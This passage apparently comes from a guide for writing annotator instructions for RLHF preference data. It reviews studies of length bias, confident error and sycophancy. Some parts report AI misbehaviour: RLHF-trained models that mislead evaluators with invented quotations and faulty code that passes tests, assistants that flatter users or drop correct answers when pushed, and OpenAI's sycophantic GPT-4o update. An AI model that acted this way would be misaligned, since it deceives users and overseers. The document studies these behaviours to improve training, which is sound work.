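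Control pairs can test whether annotators apply the rule. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a suitable design to test automated judges. It padded some answers without improving them, truncated others so that information was missing, and had the judges compare each altered answer with its original. Both kinds of pair are useful because an annotator who simply prefers shorter answers could do well on the padded pairs but would fail on the truncated ones.

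| Annotator's habit | Original against padded copy | Original against truncated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the content | Right | Right |
| Always picks the longer answer | Wrong | Right |
| Always picks the shorter answer | Right | Wrong |
| Clicks at random | Right half the time | Right half the time |

Three of the five automated judges favoured padding but still preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time. Anthropic's Claude slightly disfavoured padding and preferred the complete answer 96% of the time. If a team tests its annotators only on padded pairs, someone who simply dislikes long answers would get a perfect score.

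### When the preference for brevity overcorrects

Telling annotators to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers can create a bias towards short answers, as the earlier calculation for HelpSteer3 showed. A team can avoid this by leaving tied pairs out of training. In the remaining comparisons, the longer answer should win as often as it serves the user better, a share that varies with the prompts and models and need not be half. A team that adjusts its guideline until long and short answers win equally often may be teaching annotators to reject useful detail.

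Reward models can already err in this direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school-level maths problems by checking how often they scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The correct solution was concise in some pairs and verbose in others. A language model produced the verbose solutions by rewriting solutions at two to three times the length with the same final answer.

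| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards length, but the other four models did better when the correct solution was concise. Some penalty for wordiness is reasonable, since the rewriting instructions asked for expansion for its own sake. But a preference for brevity can become strong enough to override correctness. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wrong solution higher in about 44% of cases where the correct one was verbose. These figures don't explain why the models penalise length, so they aren't evidence that instructions to annotators caused it.

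The instruction is also risky when annotators don't know the subject. Someone without medical training may mistake a sentence about drug interactions for padding. One safeguard is to let annotators favor a response for being shorter only if they can quote the text they would cut from the longer one and say why the user wouldn't miss it. Otherwise they should mark a tie, which the team leaves out of training. This takes more time, but it limits the instruction to padding that annotators have identified and lets reviewers check their reasons. The team can also correct for length statistically later, when it audits its labels.

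### Whether such an instruction works

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a length rule on human annotators, so there is no direct evidence that such a rule reduces length bias. The closest results concern other instructions. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with an error checklist suggests that directing annotators' attention can matter, but the checklist didn't target length.

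A comparison by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that specific criteria might help. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave a general preference, the preferred answers were 36% longer than the others. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, they were 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues think the separate scores may explain the smaller gap. But the two datasets also used different prompts and answers, and the judge in both was a language model rather than a person.

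Researchers disagree about how much bias they can prevent while collecting preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) says that many collections leave the criteria for judging answers too vague, and recommends clear rubrics to stop even experts from judging citations by rough heuristics. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, describes length bias as a tendency of human judgment that is hard to eliminate during collection, and proposes correcting for it afterwards. But the site collects votes from the public, who haven't had the training or practice that a team can give its annotators.

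A team can answer this question for its own annotators by running the randomized test described earlier. It needs about 610 independent judgments in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 50% in how often annotators choose a padded answer. If the rule also lowers the longer answer's win rate on pairs like the cake and bleach examples, annotators have learned to prefer short answers, and the team should remove the preference for brevity or restrict it further.

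## Instructions about confident error

Annotators can easily see which of two answers is longer, but they find false claims only if they look for them, and they seem to look less carefully when an answer sounds confident. A guideline on confident error must therefore require annotators to check an answer's claims before they judge how it reads.

### Fewer errors noticed in assertive answers

The main evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, who had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain everyday tasks. They varied the tone with an instruction that annotators never saw. They instructed the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one version, to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in another, and to use simple language in a third and complex language in a fourth. A baseline had no such instruction.

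This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked seven kinds of error, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals. "Misreported" means the answer changed information from the prompt, such as a figure in the article it summarised.

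| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misreported, crowdworkers | Misreported, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported about 57% as many factual errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in assertive ones. These aren't exact detection rates, because crowdworkers may have marked some true statements as false. The researchers' sample was also small: their percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But even if the true error rate was the same for both tones, crowdworkers reported errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones.

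The researchers think the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Complex language made little difference to how often the crowdworkers reported factual errors.

Overall quality scores were no better at exposing falsehoods. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though good answers may simply seem more assertive to people.

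### Answers trained to convince

Ordinary RLHF can also make wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model that produced it had undergone RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

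| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, although the models had barely become more accurate. Laziness doesn't explain the increase, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

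Besides sounding confident, the trained models invented more plausible quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators devised. An annotator who has learned only to distrust words like "definitely" would miss most of this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

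The first reward in the table came from judgments made without a time limit, so giving annotators more time may not be enough to prevent the problem. The study's models are now old, and its participants judged single answers. Comparing two answers might expose some errors, because annotators can check the points where the answers contradict each other.

### Annotators' dislike of expressed doubt

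If people also mark answers down for admitting doubt, that is a second way for training to make a model sound certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this in four preference datasets in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain statements to ones with phrases such as "I'm certain". The bias against hedging is small, and some of it may be justified if models hedged more when their answers were worse. One of the datasets is also synthetic, according to its title.

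People rely on plain statements about as much as emphatic ones. In a trivia game about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers. They relied on the system nearly 90% of the time whether it began "I'm certain it's" or just "It's", and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it hedged. A guideline should therefore treat a plain false statement as a confident error even if it contains no word like "certainly".

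A reward model trained on the four datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large would mean a 99.7% chance of the plain opening being preferred. But the test used only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so it doesn't show how the reward model would score complete answers.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on complete answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The bias persists in recent reward models, though the experiment can't show that annotators caused it.

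Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between crowdworkers and experts with models from 2025 or 2026. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, still cites the 2024 reward scores as its evidence of a bias in preference data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the two answers differed in acknowledging uncertainty or limitations in 14% of pairs from one human dataset, 27% from another and 36% from a third, which concentrates on questions of values. A reward model can therefore learn little about admitting doubt from most pairs.

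An assertive tone may be only weak evidence that a model has good grounds for its claim. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained its verdicts and reported how certain it was. The researchers calibrated the reported certainty against known cases. The correlation between this calibrated certainty and the measured assertiveness of the explanations was 0.3.

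In a survey of 467 Americans, the correlation between the model's certainty and how assertive people found its explanations was 0.145. That figure understates the link because the researchers had rewritten some explanations to sound more or less assertive without changing the certainty scores. For the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.194. Both correlations are too weak for annotators to rely on tone instead of checking.

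### Why choices alone teach certainty

Suppose a confident answer is right with probability p. If it is wrong, annotators notice with probability c and choose a hedged answer instead. Otherwise they choose the confident one, which therefore wins with probability

$$p + (1-p)(1-c) = 1 - c\,(1-p)$$

| Confident answer is right | Annotators catch 30% of errors | 60% of errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
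| 80% of the time | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 60% | 88% | 76% | 60% |
| 40% | 82% | 64% | 40% |
| 20% | 76% | 52% | 20% |

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the confident answer wins 88% of comparisons. Even if annotators catch every error, it still wins 60%, the same bias that led to sycophancy in the earlier example. A reward model that can't distinguish wrong confident answers from correct ones will learn to score confidence highly in general, and further optimisation will strengthen this tendency.

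Better checking helps. With perfect checking, the labels favour hedging on any recognisable kind of question where the model is wrong more than half the time. When checking catches only 30% of errors, they favour confidence even where the model is wrong 80% of the time. But even perfect checking doesn't reward calibrated doubt, meaning doubt that matches the chance of being wrong. A model that is right about drug doses 60% of the time would win more comparisons by stating every dose flatly, because each choice counts as one win or one loss, however much harm the error could do.

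A team could change this by giving extra weight in training to pairs where annotators caught a confident error. If each such pair counts w times and annotators catch every error, training favors confidence only when p exceeds w/(1 + w). With a weight of 3, the model must be right more than 75% of the time. But if p = 0.6 and annotators catch 30% of errors, caught errors make up 12% of the pairs, and the weight would have to exceed 7.3 for training to favor hedging. There appears to be no published test of such a scheme on human labels, and too large a weight could produce a model that hedges everything.

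### A model rule

A guideline could give annotators these instructions:

> Before comparing style, list the claims that would lead this user to a wrong belief or a bad decision if they were false, starting with those on which the answers disagree. Check each claim in a source you have opened yourself, and mark it "supported", "false" or "cannot verify". Don't treat a confident tone, a precise figure or a citation you haven't opened as evidence. Prefer the answer whose important claims are supported. If both answers make the same mistake, prefer the one that expresses doubt about it. Reward doubt only when it concerns a claim that is actually uncertain or wrong. If your choice depends on a claim you can't verify, mark the pair "cannot verify" and pass it to an expert.

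The third instruction matches the ranking in OpenAI's first Model Spec, which put a confident wrong answer last. Zhou and colleagues offer some support for treating that outcome as especially harmful. In another version of their trivia game, players got feedback after each decision. During the first 20 questions, the AI system gave one group five confident wrong answers and another group five needlessly hedged right answers. After its tone became reliable again, the first group scored 86% and the second 98%. People recovered from needless doubt more easily than from false confidence, although each group had only 25 members.

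The fourth instruction keeps annotators from rewarding caution for its own sake. In one of the cautious answers that Hosking and colleagues print, the model responds to a request for a sloe gin recipe by saying it knows little about sloe gin and describing ordinary gin. The doubt in that answer deserves no credit because it doesn't help the user. A general reminder that the assistant can make mistakes deserves none either, because it doesn't identify which claim to check.

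Annotators who have just looked up an answer may also think any hedge is unnecessary. They should judge the hedge by whether reliable sources settle the question, not by whether they now know the answer. Where experts disagree, a correct answer describes the disagreement.

Some recent studies have used parts of this procedure. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when answers were otherwise tied. They also had a reference answer, which annotators of real traffic rarely have. Their fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge", combines two cases that a team should keep separate, because a pair of wrong answers needs different treatment from a pair that needs an expert to judge it.

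In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), annotators answered three questions on a form before giving a preference: whether the two final answers were equivalent, which had more complete support, and whether the citations added anything of substance. Two annotators agreed on the preference in 49 of 50 pairs about financial questions, but such a small set can't show that the order of the form's questions was responsible.

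Annotators should not turn a list of claims into a points total. When lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared pieces of legal work directly, their judgments matched the intended order of quality with a rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 when they scored the pieces against an itemised list of criteria. Longer pieces were usually better in that study, so length bias may have raised the correlation for direct comparisons. Still, it is safer to have annotators use the list of claims to prepare for one overall choice.

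### One pair through the rule

In this invented pair, a user writes: "My smoke alarm was made in 2012. Should I replace it or just change the battery?"

- **Answer A:** Just change the battery. Smoke alarms last 20 years, and pressing the test button confirms that the sensor still detects smoke.
- **Answer B:** It probably needs replacing. I believe most should be replaced after about ten years, but check the date and the instructions on the back.

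An annotator who goes by tone would choose A. One who follows the rule lists three claims and searches for each.

| Claim | What the annotator finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A: alarms last 20 years | Fire-safety guidance recommends replacement after ten | False |
| A: the test button checks the sensor | Sources disagree, and it seems to depend on the model | Cannot verify |
| B: replace after about ten years | The same guidance supports it | Supported |

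The annotator can choose a response despite the unverified claim, because the first claim is enough to decide the comparison. The annotator might write, "Response B is much better than Response A because alarms need replacing after ten years, and A would leave the user relying on an expired one." B's "I believe" is a small fault, since the guidance is easy to find and the hedge is unnecessary.

Small changes to the pair would alter the verdict. If A had told the user to replace the alarm because ten years is the usual limit, it would be slightly better than B, which gives the same advice with a needless hedge. If both answers had said 20 years and only B had suggested checking the instructions, B would be better because the user might then discover the mistake. If the user had asked about the rated life of a discontinued model and the annotator couldn't find its manual, the annotator should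 send the pair to an expert.

### Time, search and expertise

Telling annotators to check facts doesn't ensure that they will. Hosking and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to look for factual errors, but they still missed most of them. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. That suggests a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading two answers and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

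The evaluators in the reading task had a similar problem. They had three minutes for each passage of about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so their results can't show how many errors the evaluators would have caught with more time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are tired or struggle to evaluate content may fall back on simple cues. Its example is length, but a confident tone is just as easy to notice.

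The time allowed for each pair should therefore depend on the number of claims to check. Checking six claims at two minutes each takes 12 minutes and costs $5 at $25 an hour, compared with $1.25 for a three-minute judgment. For 10,000 pairs, the cost rises from $12,500 to $50,000. Annotators can reduce this somewhat by starting with the claims on which the answers disagree, and they can judge pairs with few factual claims faster. Paying by the pair gives annotators an incentive to skip searches, which paying by the hour removes.

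Bonuses are a less certain remedy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting labels that an AI system had suggested, and found that paying top performers extra made no meaningful difference. Wen and colleagues also paid more for correct judgments, but their evaluators still accepted most of the wrong arguments that a model wrote after RLHF.

Expertise helps annotators recognise which claims look doubtful, but specialists also need time and a procedure to check them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for scientific prompts and software engineering experience for code. In Wen's study, students who were experienced in Python and could run the code still accepted 47.9% of the faulty programs from a model trained with RLHF.

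Teams that use specialist annotators should also avoid discarding the hardest pairs. HelpSteer3 dropped a sample if even one annotator marked neither answer as valid. Treating "cannot verify" the same way would discard many of the pairs where confident errors are hardest to detect.

### Whether to allow language-model tools

Wang and colleagues encouraged web searches but banned language-model tools for HelpSteer3, and they didn't test what difference the ban made. The main argument for such tools is that they save time. A model can list an answer's claims, find the relevant paragraph in a long document or write harder test cases for a program than a hurried annotator would. Most of the studies above also used models that are now years old, and a current model with access to search may well check a date more reliably than someone with three minutes to spare. But Wen and colleagues point out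 that most research on assisting human evaluators hasn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors.

The tool may share the bias the guideline is meant to remove. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 model compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model's answers contained expressions of certainty or doubt, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added such expressions to the stronger model's answers. The paper reports that automated judges severely penalise doubt in particular. If an annotator used a tool like this to compare answers, it would probably rate the hedged one worse.

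Annotators may also accept what the tool suggests. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected when that saved work, and their attitudes towards AI influenced how they responded to its suggestions. A tool related to the model that wrote the answers may repeat the same false claim, and the annotator could mistake this for independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4.

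A reasonable compromise is a tool that lists claims and links to possible sources but gives no verdict on the claims or the answers. Annotators would still have to open a source and record the passage they relied on. The team can give the tool to a random half of its annotators and compare the two groups on control pairs, including some where the hedged answer is right and the confident one is wrong. A team that bans such tools still needs a rule for search engines, many of which now place a machine-written summary above the results. The simplest rule is that annotators may follow the summary's links but may not cite the summary itself.

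## Instructions about agreement and flattery

Checking facts also helps annotators judge when an answer should agree with the user. In their October 2026 study for Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate. If a user adds up a bill correctly and asks for confirmation, "Yes, that's right" is the best answer. If the total is wrong, the same answer is sycophantic. Annotators therefore can't recognise sycophancy from an answer alone, and a guideline that marks down all agreement would penalise many correct answers.

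Teams may not think to cover this at all. Lambert notes that sycophancy often falls outside the criteria they give their annotators.

### Agreement in existing preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowd workers' choices from these features:

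$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature helps an answer be chosen. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

When other features were equal, workers were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Workers also favored truthful answers, so an answer that endorses a user's false belief is more likely to be chosen for matching the belief but less likely to be chosen for being untrue.

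Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an automated grader that takes the truth of the user's claim into account. A language model first labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rates each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) through a neutral response (3) to explicit validation (6). They applied the grader to conversations in which the user made at least one claim. Their margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

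| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margin in the last column is larger for HH-RLHF than for Chatbot Arena only because fewer HH-RLHF pairs tie. When the answers differ in agreeability, the more agreeable one wins 59% of the time in both datasets, about as often as the longer answer wins in HH-RLHF.

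Sharma and colleagues call matching the user's beliefs one of the most predictive features, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak. Both descriptions can be right, because every feature in the regression has a small effect, even the strongest ones. The figures also measure different things, because the regression, unlike the margin, holds the other labelled features constant. Even a small preference for agreement matters because training can amplify it.

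The overall margins combine cases where agreement is right with cases where it is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report them by kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
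| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement is justified. The margin in favor of agreement is about 15 points on valid claims and 3.4 on invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, the margin is largest when the user's moral claim is invalid. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

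Some of these figures are imprecise. The researchers report results for any group with more than 100 pairs. In a group of 100, the Arena margin of 23.4 would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. It would take about 2,200 independent pairs to reliably distinguish a margin of −2.3 in Community Alignment from zero. That dataset's annotators chose one answer out of four, and the researchers turned each choice into three pairs, which aren't independent. The evidence that these annotators penalise unwarranted agreement is therefore weaker than the evidence that they don't reward it much.

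A gentle correction also scores as more agreeable on the scale than a blunt one. Part of the Arena margin on invalid claims may come from users who preferred a polite correction to a harsh one, which isn't sycophancy. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, preferred answers in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely to show it.

The grader makes mistakes. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 items, and experts' yes-or-no judgments on 92.9% of another 99 items. Random mistakes would shrink the margins, so the true margins could be larger. Two other language models gave margins in the same direction, although models can share a bias.

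None of this shows why the datasets differ, since their prompts, models, annotators and protocols all vary. HH-RLHF's crowd workers had to choose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own, while Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values. Separating these effects would require an experiment that uses the same response pairs under different protocols.

### What users approve of

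Two studies from 2026 tested whether users prefer a more sycophantic assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. The "objective" version judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The soft version validated the user before raising concerns, and the hard version agreed even when the facts were against it. The baseline had no such instructions. When a challenger kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard version 8.7%.

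In the user studies, 200 people discussed contested policies, such as a four-day working week, and 198 others got feedback on e-mails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. The version people talked to didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final e-mails were.

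These results don't show that people dislike accuracy itself. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings after conversations about opinions and e-mails, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner instead. Each version also had only about 50 participants per study, too few to detect a small preference for sycophancy over the baseline.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to another participant. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. For a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. People rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable.

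The ordinary chatbot also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would move them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its sycophancy. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect and didn't significantly change polarisation compared with no chatbot.

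Neither study found that people want more sycophancy than ordinary models already show. Only Naveed and Fain tested a less sycophantic assistant, and its ratings fell. If labels follow the same pattern, they will make a current model's sycophancy harder to remove, though they won't push it towards cruder flattery. A guideline should therefore warn annotators that the better answer may be less pleasant to read.

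### Who should judge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that having a prompt's author judge the answers probably causes sycophancy, especially when the author is a user. In the same remark, quoted by Interconnects, he calls the choice between the author and another judge "important and understudied". His suggestion is plausible, since users can overlook their own mistakes and may not like hearing about them.

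The evidence so far is indirect. Chatbot Arena is author-coupled, meaning the same person holds the conversation and chooses between the answers, and it has a large margin on invalid moral claims. Anthropic's early collection interface, which Lambert reproduces, was also author-coupled, but HH-RLHF, which comes from that early work, has a margin of only 3.4 points on the same kind of claim. Author-coupling therefore need not produce a large margin, although paid workers may not believe everything they type.

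The problem remains even when someone other than the user judges the answers. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Five crowd workers judged each pair of answers, one that agreed persuasively with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

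This test was demanding because workers couldn't use the internet and the researchers had used a reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. It shows that persuasive falsehoods can mislead independent annotators, which is a reason to let them look things up.

The same experiment included short corrections without any explanation. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than these corrections in 95% of cases. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions and less often overall. Length may explain part of the difference. A team should not always pair a polished agreement with a curt correction, because annotators may then choose the agreement for its explanation, and the reward model will learn to favour both agreement and explanation.

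To test Schulman's idea, a team could have authors and independent annotators judge the same pairs of answers, with one agreeing and one correcting answer in each pair. Suppose the author and the annotator choose differently on 30% of pairs, and the author picks the agreeing answer in two-thirds of those cases. Authors would then pick the agreeing answer 10 percentage points more often than annotators. About 230 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Apparently nobody has published such a test, although it would be cheap to run.

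Separating the two roles is harder in longer conversations. Lambert points out that collecting these conversations isn't really practical if the prompt's author can't choose between the answers, because the conversation has to continue in real time. One compromise is to let the software pick at random which answer the conversation continues from, and to send both answers to an independent annotator later. The author will sometimes have to continue from the worse answer, but if authors chose, later turns would mostly follow the answers they liked, and the data would include fewer examples of how people respond to correction.

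### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a model is trained directly on users' approval. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

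The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and that the resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

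OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment with the ratings removed, so their share of the blame is unknown.

The model passed review partly because users liked it. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, a test that relies on thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns. Training had used the same kind of approval, so good results couldn't reveal that the approval was misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its checks before release tested for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour.

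User votes can still help a team find prompts because, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user may give a thumbs-down because the answer was wrong or because it corrected them. Independent annotators should decide which before the vote affects a label.

OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A team whose product keeps a memory of each user should include such profiles in some of the prompts it gives annotators.

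### A model rule

A guideline could say:

> Before you compare the answers, decide whether what the user says or assumes is true, partly true, false, disputed, impossible to verify or a matter of taste. The user's confidence, status and feelings don't change this. Prefer the answer that confirms a true claim, corrects a false one, completes a partly true one or explains the dispute. Don't prefer an answer for endorsing something nobody can verify. Except on matters of taste, ask whether you would choose the same answer if the user had said the opposite. Judge warmth separately from endorsement, and use it only to choose between answers that treat the claim equally well. Give no credit for contradicting the user without good reason, or for praise the user's work doesn't deserve.

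If annotators first decide whether the claim is correct, a persuasive answer is less likely to sway them. The sentence about confidence matters most when a user pushes back. When Sharma and colleagues responded to assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Annotators should not prefer an answer that changes position unless the user has given new evidence or a good argument, or the earlier answer was wrong.

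Annotators can notice when they are following the user by asking whether they would choose the same answer if the user had stated the opposite view. Suppose a user writes, "If a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%, the price is back where it started." One answer says that the two changes cancel out. The other says that the price ends up 4% lower, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The second answer would still be right if the user had said that the price would end up lower, so an annotator whose choice would change with the user's view is rewarding agreement.

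A team can turn this into a control pair by showing each version of the user's message to half its annotators, with the same two answers. If 25% choose the false answer when the user believes it and 10% choose it when the user doesn't, agreement with the user accounts for about 15 points. The other 10 points probably reflect trouble with percentages. The answers can't open with "yes" or "no", because they have to fit both messages.

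The rule separates warmth from endorsement because a model can learn one along with the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Banning warmth would be a poor response, since people found Naveed and Fain's objective assistant disrespectful even though its instructions told it to be respectful. Annotators should be free to prefer a kind correction to a cold one.

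### A false claim, a valid claim and a matter of taste

These invented pairs show how the rule works.

| What the user writes | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| I always rinse raw chicken to get rid of the bacteria. That's the safest way, isn't it? | You're right to be careful! Rinsing it under the tap washes most of the bacteria away before you cook it. | It's safer not to rinse it. The water splashes bacteria around the sink, and cooking the chicken through kills them. |
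| My colleague says the plural of "octopus" has to be "octopi". I think "octopuses" is fine. Am I right? | Yes. "Octopuses" is the usual plural in English, and dictionaries accept it. | Your colleague has a point. "Octopuses" is common, but "octopi" is the only correct plural. |
| I've painted my small hall dark green and I love it. What colour lampshade would suit it? | Cream or mustard would stand out well against dark green. | Dark paint makes a small hall feel cramped. I'd repaint it white before choosing a lampshade. |

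The user's claim about chicken is false, so B is much better. An annotator might write, "Response B is much better than Response A because rinsing spreads bacteria, and A encourages a habit that could make someone ill." A third answer would be slightly better than B if it began "It's sensible to think about bacteria, but rinsing spreads them" and then gave the same advice, because it would praise the user's concern without endorsing the method. An answer that called rinsing "a sensible precaution that some cooks prefer to skip" would be as polite but would leave the user with the false belief.

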